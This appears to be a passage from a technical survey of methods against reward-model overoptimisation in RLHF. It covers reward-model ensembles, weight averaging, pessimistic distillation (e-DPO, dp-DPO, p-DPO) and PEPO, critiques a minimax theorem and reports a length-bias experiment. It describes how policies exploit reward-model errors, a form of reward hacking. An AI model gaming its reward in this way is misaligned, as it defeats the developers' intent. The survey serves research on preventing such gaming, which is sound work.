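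The two penalties differ on small disagreements. Suppose four of the five models agree and the fifth scores the answer a points higher. The mean then rises by 0.2a, the variance by 0.16a² and the standard deviation by 0.4a. With c = 0.5, the variance penalty outweighs the rise in the mean only if a exceeds 2.5. With c = 0.1, a must exceed 12.5, and the repetitive answer would still outscore the plain one, 1.08 to 1.00. A penalty of one standard deviation outweighs the rise whatever the size of a. The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If all the scores double, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so the developer has to tune c again.

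*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving a reward less weight in training when ensemble members disagree or human annotators gave very different ratings. The zero point of the reward scale matters here too. If the discount multiplies the score by a factor below one, it lowers positive rewards but raises negative ones.

### Averaging parameters instead of scores

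Scoring with five independent reward models takes five times as much computation as scoring with one. In reinforcement learning, all five models have to score every new response.

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their parameters one by one. This gives a single reward model of the original size, so there is no need to run several models. Averaging the parameters of two unrelated neural networks would normally produce a useless one, but it works here because the models are linearly mode connected, which means that models on a straight line between their parameters still perform well.

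A short calculation shows how the result relates to an ordinary ensemble. Let θ_i be the parameters of member i, θ̄ their average, and g the gradient of the score at θ̄. If the members are close together, then

r(θ_i) ≈ r(θ̄) + g · (θ_i − θ̄).

The differences θ_i − θ̄ sum to zero, so averaging both sides over the members leaves r(θ̄) on the right. The averaged model's score is therefore roughly the mean of the members' scores. This approximation is worst where the members differ greatly, which is also where an ensemble is most useful.

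Weight averaging produces only one score, so a developer can't use it to measure disagreement among the ensemble members or apply a conservative rule. The members must also share their pretraining, which rules out the more varied ensembles from separate pretraining runs.

### Oracle labels with 25% flipped

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in the oracle set-up of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. The oracle, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and in the main experiments each ensemble member had only 44 million.

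The first experiments used best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. On clean labels, the ensembles raised the final oracle score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Averaging the models' rewards led to overoptimisation with flipped labels, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not.

Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains in reward, which depend on where the reward scale has its zero. With flipped labels and n = 12,500, the ensemble's response got a higher oracle score than a single model's on about 58% of prompts, whichever rule combined the members' scores. When the ensemble's members had 1.3 billion parameters, the win rate was 72% for the mean and 74% for the variance penalty, so the ensemble still helped with larger reward models.

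In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimisation but did not stop it. Combining them with a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in the final score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, and the final score was much lower. With flipped labels, policies trained with the variance penalty and β = 0.01 beat those trained on a single reward model 63% of the time.

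With flipped labels, the variance between ensemble members' scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised their mean score, but by only about 20% when training penalised the variance. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members overrated, which helps to explain the results.

The results did not depend much on the settings. Four members did about as well as five, while three did noticeably worse, and most values of c worked. The benefit remained with 35% of the labels flipped, and the ensembles stayed stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. Coste and colleagues also found that held-out loss did not predict which single reward models would lead to overoptimisation. The model with the highest loss did not lead to it, while some with lower losses did.

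### Human labels

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels with no added errors for both summaries and dialogues. They compared single reward models with ensembles of five, whose members differed in either the fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed, and took the mean of each ensemble's scores. The table gives the win rate of best-of-n responses over the starting model's, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for dialogues. They used a larger T5 reward model to judge the results.

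| Task and size of each member | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogues, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogues, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogues, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

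Ensembles beat single models in every row, and different pretraining seeds added more than different fine-tuning seeds alone. However, a larger single model can give a similar gain. Five 770-million-parameter models with different pretraining seeds (3.85 billion parameters in total) matched one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and beat it slightly on dialogues. Five of the smallest models (1.1 billion in total) did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model on both tasks.

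The choice of combining rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For the largest ensembles with different pretraining, win rates on summaries ranged from 88.3% for the minimum to 90.0% for the mean. The conservative rules slightly beat the mean only for the smaller models on summaries.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point and showed the limits of the ensembles. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for dialogue policies trained with the smallest reward models, again using the mean.

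| KL penalty β | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

As the penalty weakens, the single model's policy gets worse first, followed by the policy of the ensemble with shared pretraining. The ensemble with different pretraining allows more optimisation before the score falls, but its policy eventually overoptimises too. With members of 3 billion parameters, both kinds of ensemble kept improving down to β = 0.01, while the single model declined slightly.

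The larger T5 model was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels, to compare the responses. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles' responses as better, but its comparisons showed more overoptimisation than the T5 model's evaluations did, even with the largest reward models. Some of the remaining failures came from errors that every member of an ensemble made.

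### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles can counter overoptimisation effectively, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles only reduce it. Their results differ less than their conclusions, because Coste and colleagues also found that conservative ensembles did not stop overoptimisation in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

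The labels probably explain much of the remaining difference. Random flips don't depend on a response's content, so they give the members no common reason to overrate the same responses. Members with different seeds will often make errors on different responses, and a conservative rule can detect this disagreement. Human labels also reflect shared tastes, such as a preference for longer summaries, which all members learn. In the oracle study, the same model produced the original labels and judged the results, so apart from the flips, a reward model could learn only the judge's own preferences.

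The two studies also optimised differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the score and the KL divergence during single training runs, mostly of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of β, for up to 20,000 steps. They point out that a policy partway through training may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses possible at that distance from the reference model, which could hide some of the reward model's errors. The stable 10,000-step runs in the oracle study are evidence against this explanation, but only for that policy and those labels.

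The mean failed with flipped labels but did well with human ones, perhaps partly because the amount of best-of-n sampling differed. By the usual formula, n = 12,500 allows a KL divergence of up to 8.4, compared with 3.2 for n = 64. A larger n gives more chances to find a response that one member badly overrates. The flips also made the members disagree much more before optimisation began, which made the mean easier to exploit.

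### Larger and cheaper ensembles

Most of the reward models in these two studies were small even by 2023 standards. In 2025, Dai and colleagues tested larger ones, in ensembles of four members with 774 million, 1.1 billion or 2.7 billion parameters each. The policy, which had 7 billion parameters, still overoptimised with both the minimum and the variance penalty. Human error can't be the reason, because an oracle based on Llama 3 labelled the training data. A more capable policy may be better at finding responses that all the members overrate, but the experiment did not vary the policy's size.

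Adapter ensembles need less memory, so their members can be larger. Zhang and colleagues built three-member ensembles on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and had GPT-4 compare the resulting responses with those of an older model. Ensembles gave higher win rates than a single reward model in both best-of-n sampling, with n up to 200, and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, adapters did as well as three independent models. In reinforcement learning, the independent models did not fit in memory, and adapters did better than separate output layers, scoring 4.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench compared with 4.20, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Combining the members' rewards by their mean worked about as well as using the lower confidence bound.

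*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tries to get the benefit of an ensemble from a single model by merging experts. An expert is one of several parallel copies of a feed-forward layer, the part of a language model that processes each token separately.

1. Copy each feed-forward layer of a fine-tuned language model into eight experts.
2. Keep one expert active for every token, with a fixed weight of 0.75. Let a small router choose two, four or six of the other seven for each token and divide the remaining weight of 0.25 among them.
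3. Train this model on preference pairs, so that the experts become different from one another.
4. Merge the eight experts into one layer by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The shared expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and 1,000 preference pairs determine the weights of the others.

The merged model is the same size as an ordinary reward model. Fu and Xue measured the resource use for a language model with 1.1 billion parameters.

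| Reward model | Training time | Time to score 32 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.0 hours | 382 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4.0 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Experts before merging | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Experts after merging | 2.0 hours | 382 ms |

They then trained policies by reinforcement learning and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compare the responses. With six experts chosen per token, the merged model's policy won 22.0% of comparisons against the policy trained on the mean of a four-member ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. With four experts, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. During training, the merged model's policy rose above the ensemble and weight-averaging policies in oracle score, but its score still declined after peaking.

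These reward models were weak. On human judgements of helpfulness, the single model ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly, worse than guessing, while the ensemble using the mean reached 55.0% and the merged model 57.6%. Merging therefore seems to be an alternative to a small ensemble that takes less compute, but gains over such a weak single model may not hold for the larger reward models in current use.

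In the same comparisons, the ensemble lost to the merged model with six experts by 4.4 percentage points when it used the mean, 10.2 with the variance penalty and 16.8 with the minimum. Fu and Xue, like Eisenstein and colleagues, trained on human preferences without flipping any labels, and in both studies the mean generally did at least as well as the conservative rules. The best evidence for conservative rules comes from the experiments with randomly flipped labels.

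## Training against a set of plausible reward models

Conservative ensemble rules lower the scores of individual responses. Fisch and colleagues extend reward-model distillation with pessimistic distillation, which is conservative about the policy as a whole. It takes a set of reward models that are all plausible given the labels and looks for the policy that does best under whichever model is least favourable to it.

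### The pessimistic objective

For a set S of reward models, the best policy π is the one that maximises

min over r in S of {E_π[r] − E_ref[r]} − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π[r] is the average reward of responses drawn from the policy, and E_ref[r] is the same average for the reference model. Their difference is the policy's gain. Subtracting E_ref[r] removes each reward model's arbitrary zero point, which would otherwise affect which model is least favourable.

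The reference model scores zero on this objective because its gain is zero under every reward model and its KL divergence from itself is zero. The best policy therefore scores at least zero. If the true reward is in the set, that policy cannot do worse than the reference model once the KL penalty is included.

The guarantee depends on which reward models are in the set. Suppose the two answers about the sky are equally likely under the reference model and β = 1. If a reward model scores the shorter answer t points higher and the policy gives that answer probability p, the gain is t(p − ½). The last column of the table shows the policy's true gain minus the KL penalty when the true difference is 1.2.

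| Reward differences in the set | Probability of the shorter answer | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.31 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 1.2 and 3 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| −0.8, 1.2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first set contains only a teacher with a length bias, not the true reward, and the policy ends up worse than the reference model. The third set contains the true reward and an exaggerated version of it. The pessimistic policy follows the smaller reward difference, which is the correct one in this case. Adding the biased teacher to that set means that no change to the policy is an improvement under all three reward models, so the policy stays where it started. A developer who adds reward models as a precaution can easily end up with a set under which the policy cannot improve.

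### Theorem 2 and its missing condition

Searching over all policies and reward models at once is hard, but Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues narrows the search. Each reward model r in the set has its own optimal policy, π_r, given by the usual formula. According to the theorem, the pessimistic solution is whichever of these policies has the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference model, KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). This divergence averages over responses drawn from the reference model, whereas the usual penalty averages over responses drawn from the policy. The forward divergence is large when the policy assigns very little probability to responses that the reference model would give.

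The proof has three steps.

1. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, so that one first fixes a reward model and then finds the best policy for it.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is π_r. Its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z, and the reference model's average reward is β log Z − β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r). The difference between them is β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_r).
3. Choose the reward model for which this value is smallest.

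The second and third steps are correct, but the first needs a condition missing from the theorem. Finding the best policy for a known reward model is easier than finding one that must do well under all of them, so the swapped problem can have a higher value than the original. The standard minimax theorem guarantees equal values when the objective is linear in the reward and concave in the policy, as it is here, and when the sets of policies and reward models are both convex, meaning that each contains every weighted average of its members. The set of all policies is convex, but a list of five reward models is not.

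A small counterexample, which is not from the paper, shows the gap. Two responses are equally likely under the reference model, and β = 1. One teacher gives them rewards of +1 and −1, and the other gives them −1 and +1.

| Policy | Probabilities | Gain, first teacher | Gain, second teacher | KL penalty | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
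| First teacher's policy | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.33 | −1.09 |
| Second teacher's policy | 0.12, 0.88 | −0.76 | 0.76 | 0.33 | −1.09 |

Any move away from the reference model is a loss under one of the two teachers, so the reference model is the true optimum. Theorem 2 is restricted to the teachers' own policies. These are equally far from the reference model, so either would qualify under the theorem, and both have a worst-case value of about −1.09. The swapped problem has a value of 0.43, compared with 0 for the original.

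The theorem holds if the set of reward models also includes every weighted average of them. Adding these averages leaves the pessimistic objective unchanged, because a policy's gain under an average of two models lies between its gains under each. It also makes the set convex, so the swap is valid, and the solution is the policy closest to the reference model among those that are optimal for some weighted average. In the counterexample, the equally weighted average gives both responses a reward of zero, so its optimal policy is the reference model.

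The uncorrected theorem can also select the wrong teacher. In the last row of the earlier table, it would select the biased teacher, because that teacher has the smallest reward difference and so its policy is closest to the reference model. That policy gives the shorter answer 31% of the time, and its worst-case value is −0.64. For the set with reward differences of 1.2 and 3, the theorem gives the right answer without correction, because no mixture of the two is closer to zero than 1.2.

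### The loss of e-DPO

In practice, Fisch and colleagues replace the theorem's constraint with a penalty. Let t_i be the difference between teacher i's scores for the two responses in a pair, and let d be the policy's implicit reward difference. The loss is

min over i of {average of (t_i − d)²} + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π),

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With an ensemble of teachers, they call the method e-DPO. For each batch of pairs, the training program computes every teacher's distillation error, selects the teacher with the smallest one, and takes a gradient step on that error plus the penalty. With stored scores, extra teachers add little to the cost of training the policy.

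Like the pessimistic objective, this loss contains a minimum over reward models, but it selects the reward model that the policy already matches best, whereas the objective selects the one under which the policy gains least. Suppose the reward models have differences of −0.8, 1.2 and 3, and the policy starts at d = 0. The squared errors are then 0.64, 1.44 and 9, so the loss selects the biased reward model, whose difference is −0.8. Each step towards −0.8 reduces that model's error and increases the others', so training on this pair alone ends at the biased model's policy. For that policy, the pessimistic objective would select the reward model with a difference of 3, which the policy matches worst.

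A policy that starts at the reference model can most easily match the reward model whose scores for the two responses differ least. When the reward models all rank the responses the same way and differ only in the size of the gap, this is also the cautious choice. When their rankings conflict, the policy may follow the reward model with the smallest gap even if its ranking is wrong. A reward model can have small gaps simply because its training stopped early.

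e-DPO chooses the best-matching teacher for each batch, so the teacher can change from one batch to the next. Fisch and colleagues found that different teachers matched the policy on different training examples. The final policy may therefore combine the teachers in a way that does not correspond to any one of them or to a fixed mixture. Such a combination can be useful if each teacher is reliable on different prompts, but the theorem does not describe it. e-DPO's strong results on length-biased data do not confirm that it finds the pessimistic policy.

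A loss that matched the corrected theorem more closely would allow any weighted average of the teachers' differences as its target. In the example, weights of 0.6 on −0.8 and 0.4 on 1.2 give a target of zero, so the policy would stay at the reference model. Fisch and colleagues do not report trying this.

### One teacher or none

With a single teacher, the method is called dp-DPO, and the loss is ordinary distillation plus the forward KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues show that this is still pessimistic, because the penalty has the same effect as enlarging the set to include every reward model whose differences lie within an average squared distance λ of the teacher's. A larger γ corresponds to a larger λ. If the teacher's difference is 1.2 and λ is 0.25, the set contains every difference from 0.7 to 1.7, and the pessimistic policy uses 0.7.

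The missing condition causes no problem when there is one teacher. If two reward models are within a given squared distance of the teacher, their average is too, which makes the set convex and the swap valid. With several teachers, the enlarged set consists of one such region around each teacher. Gaps between the regions make the set non-convex, so the swap is no longer guaranteed to be valid.

The penalty also helps with answers that the labelled pairs don't cover. In the earlier example with "it just is" as a third answer, the collapsed policy that nearly always gave that answer had zero distillation error on the labelled pair, but its forward KL divergence is 5.2. The smallest possible divergence with zero distillation error is 0.14, for a policy that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.61, 0.19 and 0.20. Even a very small γ favours this policy over the collapsed one. The bad answer,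 "it just is", keeps exactly its original probability of 0.20, because the penalty contains no information about its quality.

A small γ has almost no effect on the labelled pair itself. With β = 1 and γ = 0.01 (the highest γ that Fisch and colleagues used), the policy's difference settles at 1.199 instead of 1.2. The penalty could have a larger effect in a real language model, where training on one response changes the probabilities of many others.

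The same penalty also works without a teacher. Pessimistic DPO, or p-DPO, adds it to the DPO loss:

p-DPO loss = DPO loss + γ · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The corresponding set contains every reward whose DPO loss is within some margin of the lowest possible loss. On a single label, a margin of 0.1 makes any reward difference above about 2.25 plausible, and the pessimistic policy uses the smallest of these. This set is also convex, because the DPO loss is a convex function of the reward differences.

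Unlike DPO, p-DPO has a finite optimum on a single label. If the loser's probability fell to zero, the forward KL divergence would be infinite, while the DPO loss can never fall below zero to compensate. Fisch and colleagues derive the exact value in a simplified case, where they apply the penalty only to the two labelled responses and hold the winner's probability fixed. The optimum is then

d = log(β/γ − 1), for γ below β/2.

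With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this difference is log 9, or about 2.2, which cDPO would also reach with an error rate of γ/β, here 10%. At this β, it still multiplies the odds of the winner against the loser by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A flipped label has the same optimum with the two responses exchanged, so p-DPO limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't correct it.

Two smaller findings favour the penalty. In a chain of three responses, the extra label that shrinks IPO's differences barely changes p-DPO's probabilities. The penalty also slowed the fall in probability of both the preferred and the dispreferred responses when Fisch and colleagues compared runs with and without it, even though they computed it on other responses, sampled from the reference model.

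### A supervised loss as a form of pessimism

Apart from a constant, the forward KL penalty is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses drawn from the reference model. This is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. Developers had already found that adding a supervised loss to DPO helped keep preferred responses probable. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for adding it.

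Liu and colleagues' objective has no fixed set of plausible reward models. It chooses the best policy for a reward model that minimises the sum of its loss on the labels and the reward it gives to the policy. A reward model can therefore give the policy low reward only to the extent that it still fits the labels. They also swap a maximum and a minimum, but they state regularity conditions under which they prove the two problems equivalent. The swapped problem reduces to the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised loss on example responses. The theory guides the choice of these responses, which can be the preferred responses in the dataset or the initial model's own. With the initial model's responses, the loss is the same as p-DPO's.

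They illustrate the method with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only label ranks a above b. The last row of the table shows what the same loss would do if that label were wrong.

| Policy | a | b | c | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| A possible DPO solution | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| DPO with a supervised loss on the preferred response | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
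| The same, with the label flipped | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The method protects against gaps in the data much better than against errors in the labels. The supervised loss removes the unseen response c, which the forward KL penalty towards the reference model would leave at 10%. But it assumes the preferred response is good. When the label is wrong, the policy learns to imitate the worse response and does worse than the reference model.

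Liu and colleagues prove that with N preference comparisons, the policy's true reward is at most about C²√(K/N) below that of any chosen comparison policy. K measures the complexity of the class of reward models, and C measures how well the data cover the comparison policy's responses. The main advantage over the known guarantees for DPO is that the data need not cover responses that only bad policies would give. In tests on two 7-billion-parameter chat models, they report that training with the supervised loss reduced the drop in the probability of preferred responses and did better than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

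### PEPO

Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires example responses that the preference data cover well. This coverage is hard to check when the data come from other companies' models, whose probabilities are not public. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimisation) to need neither those probabilities nor a reward model.

1. Divide the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
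2. Train one policy on each subset with a modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen language model and differ only in their low-rank adapters.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, and rescale these values so that they add up to one.

The modified loss uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. In the ordinary model, the two responses' chances of winning must add up to one, so underestimating one chance means overestimating the other. When ties are allowed, the two chances can add up to less than one, so both estimates can be conservative.

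Suppose two policies trained in this way disagree about the three answers to the question about the sky.

| | Shorter answer | Longer answer | "It just is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Lower of the two | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Rescaled | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

The second policy assigns far too much probability to the useless answer, but the combined policy gives it only 8% of the time. A flipped label can distort only the one policy whose subset contains it, which should make PEPO resistant to isolated errors. The rule also handles the counterexample to Theorem 2 correctly, since the lower probability is 0.12 for both responses, which rescales to 0.50 each.

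Rescaling the probabilities would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the policies assigns to that response, divided by the probability assigned by the policy it was drawn from. This accepts 65% of draws in the example but only 24% in the counterexample, where the policies contradict each other. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could reply "I do not know" when too many draws are rejected.

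PEPO's guarantee, like that of Liu and colleagues, depends on how well the data cover one chosen comparison policy π*. For one prompt, the measure of coverage is the sum over responses of π*(y)²/π_data(y), where π_data is the distribution that the responses in the dataset came from. If the three answers make up 50%, 49% and 1% of the data, and π* gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the sum is 1.6. DPO's guarantee uses the largest value of this sum for any policy, which here is 100, for a policy that always answers "it just is".

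The proof covers only problems with a finite list of prompts and responses and a separate parameter for each. Its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, which is extremely large for a language model. The theorem also requires more policies than the experiments suggest are useful, and adding policies leaves less data for each. With one prompt, 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 21 policies, but in a simulation with 20 responses, three worked best.

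Barla and colleagues trained language models on UltraFeedback. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. The table gives each method's highest win rate during training. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes χ²PO, which adds a stronger penalty than the KL divergence for moving away from the reference model.

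| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO | DPO with a supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead over DPO is clear for Llama and slight for Mistral. PEPO's advantage was larger with longer training. DPO's win rate rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's stayed high, including for a 34-billion-parameter model. The supervised loss did no better than DPO for Llama and much worse for Mistral. However, Barla and colleagues applied that loss to both responses in each pair, so the result is not evidence against imitating only the preferred responses.

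These results come from a faster version of PEPO that uses the ensemble's lowest probability for each next token, without rejecting whole responses, and the guarantee does not cover it. In a test on a Llama model, rejection sampling won 72.7% of comparisons after one pass through the data, compared with 67.8% for the faster version, but took about three times as long. That test replaced the minimum with the average probability minus a tenth of the standard deviation, because the minimum rejected too many responses. All versions of PEPO need every adapter each time the model writes a response, while distillation produces a single policy. The experiments also used UltraFeedback's original labels, so PEPO's resistance to flipped labels remains untested.

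### Penalties for sparse comparisons

Another way to be pessimistic is to estimate an error margin for each response's reward and subtract it. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, assume that the true reward of response y lies within κ(y) of the estimate. They leave the reference model's reward out of the objective, so the worst case is the lowest reward in each response's interval, regardless of the policy. The optimal policy is then the DPO policy with each probability multiplied by exp(−κ(y)/β) and rescaled. A developer could in principle apply this correction to an existing DPO model without retraining it.

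The margin κ comes from a graph in which each response is a point and each comparison adds weight to the line between two points. Responses with few comparisons have wide margins. If judges compare the shorter and longer answers 100 times but compare the longer answer and "it just is" only once, the margin for "it just is" is about twice as wide as the other two margins. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the intervals contain the true rewards with high probability if the comparisons link all the responses and the rewards are bounded.

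Typical preference data lack this structure because they have only two responses per prompt. Both responses then have the same margin, the two factors cancel when the probabilities are rescaled, and the policy does not change. Responses outside the dataset have no links, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The tests reflect this limit. In a small simulated grid world with unevenly distributed comparisons, the method earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. But with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model and a simpler score for ambiguous prompts, the share of pairs ranked correctly stayed at 58%.

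*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning. It argues that its training penalty is equivalent to optimising the worst reward in a confidence set around the fitted reward model, assuming the reward is a linear function of fixed features.

A softer worst case avoids the choice between one teacher and all of them. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives an adjusted reward for each response,

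−β log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where the average runs over the plausible reward models. It approaches their mean score when β is large and their minimum when β is small. If the scores are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), so β also determines how much to subtract for disagreement, and the developer has one constant fewer to tune.

In the earlier ensemble example, the repetitive answer had the higher mean because one of five models gave it a score of 5.0. At β = 1, its adjusted reward is 0.72, below the plain answer's 0.99. At β = 10, the order reverses, with 1.25 for the repetitive answer and 1.00 for the plain one. The normal approximation would give the repetitive answer −0.22 at β = 1 instead of the exact 0.72, because the one very high score makes the distribution of scores far from normal.

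## A test with a length bias planted in the data

The e-DPO loss uses the teacher that the policy already matches best, and the theory does not establish whether this helps in practice. Fisch and colleagues tested it on Reddit summaries, using training sets in which they controlled how often the longer summary was preferred.

### Seven training sets with correct labels

The researchers trained an oracle reward model on the human preference labels, then replaced every human label with the oracle's choice. The longer summary won in 61% of the relabelled pairs, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens. From these pairs they drew seven training sets of 30,000. The longer summary won in 20% of the pairs in one set, 30% in the next, and so on up to 80%.

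Every label in these sets agrees with the oracle, so the experiment tests annotation shift without label noise. In the 20% set, a rule that always picks the shorter summary agrees with 80% of the labels, but on the original pairs it would agree with only about 39%. The 60% set has almost the original proportion, so it shows what happens without a shift.

All the policies started from the small PaLM 2 model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. Fisch and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with four variants: distillation from one teacher (d-DPO), the same with the forward KL penalty (dp-DPO), DPO with that penalty but no teacher (p-DPO), and the ensemble method (e-DPO). The single teacher was trained on the same 30,000 pairs as the policy, so its data had the same skewed proportion. The oracle then scored each policy's summaries of new posts.

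Fisch and colleagues trained each policy for 10,000 steps, or about five passes through its data. They used a validation set to choose the stopping point and β (or IPO's equivalent constant). The best β was higher when shorter summaries usually won. This makes sense because a policy should change less when its training data are misleading. If the oracle also scored the validation summaries, as seems likely, every method had help that a developer with real data would lack, and DPO probably gained the most from it.

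### Five teachers with different length biases

For e-DPO, Fisch and colleagues drew five subsets from each training set and trained one teacher on each subset. The longer summary was the preferred one in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the pairs, depending on the subset. In the 50% subset, length does not predict the label, so the teacher has to rely on other features. The teacher trained on the 80% subset learns to favour length even if the full training set favours brevity.

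Changing the proportion means leaving pairs out. The 20% training set contains only 6,000 pairs where the longer summary won, and this limits the size of the subsets.

| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Largest possible subset of the 20% set |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30,000 |
| 40% | 15,000 |
| 50% | 12,000 |
| 60% | 10,000 |
| 80% | 7,500 |

The reward models trained for 3,000 steps with 64 pairs per step, so the last teacher would have gone through each of its pairs about 26 times. That many passes could make a teacher memorise its labels, though here the labels were correct.

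### Where distillation helped

When the longer summary won in 20 to 50% of the training pairs, all three distillation methods scored higher than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally the best. At 70% and 80%, single-teacher distillation did best and again beat both DPO and IPO (p < 0.01). Fisch and colleagues claim no significant advantage at 60%, which is close to the proportion in the original data.

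Pessimistic DPO without a teacher had no advantage over the distilled variants, so the forward KL penalty alone does not explain the gains. Better data cannot explain the success of single-teacher distillation either, because its teacher learned from the same skewed pairs as DPO. One possible reason is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar data, as Lin and colleagues found. Another, which the experiment does not separate from the first, is that the teacher's finite targets kept the policy from moving too far in a misleading direction.

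The significance tests and error bars cover only variation between test prompts. They show that these particular policies differed, but training again with another random seed could change the size of the gaps. Fisch and colleagues say pilot results were fairly stable across seeds, but cost kept them from checking this for every method and setting.

They also tried an ensemble of checkpoints, copies of one reward model saved at different points in its training, but it brought no gain. All the checkpoints had learned from the same pairs, so they probably all had the length bias, to different degrees. The policies that Barla and colleagues trained on separate subsets could have the same problem, because unless a developer sorts the pairs by length, each subset will have about the same share of pairs in which the longer response won. The success of e-DPO therefore seems to depend on knowing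 which feature is misleading and building reward models that treat it differently.

### Why the policy matched teachers with the opposite bias

Fisch and colleagues tracked which teacher came closest to the policy's implicit reward on each training example. When shorter summaries usually won in the training set, the closest teacher was mostly one that had learned to favour longer summaries, and vice versa. They suggest that e-DPO works because the policy can learn from teachers that don't share the bias of its training data.

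A calculation shows how the loss can produce this pattern. Suppose the winner of every pair is 1 point better in quality, and two of three teachers add half a point for their preferred length. The table applies to the 20% training set, before the policy has moved from the reference model.

| Teacher | Score difference when the shorter summary wins (80% of pairs) | Score difference when the longer summary wins (20%) | Average squared error |
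|---|---|---|---|
| Favours shorter summaries | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.85 |
| Ignores length | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Favours longer summaries | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.65 |

At this point e-DPO selects the teacher with the smallest differences overall. In this test, that is the teacher that favours longer summaries, because on most pairs its reward for length partly offsets its reward for quality. The loss does not account for the skew in the training set, and e-DPO does not select the teacher that ignores length, even though that teacher is the most accurate of the three on quality.

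On the 80% training set, the same calculation selects the teacher that favours shorter summaries. But the oracle favours longer ones. Matching a teacher with the opposite bias to the training data therefore moves the policy towards the oracle's preferences when the data favour shorter summaries, and away from them when the data favour longer ones. This fits the results, since e-DPO was best at the low end and single-teacher distillation at the high end. The order might well have been reversed if the oracle had preferred shorter summaries.

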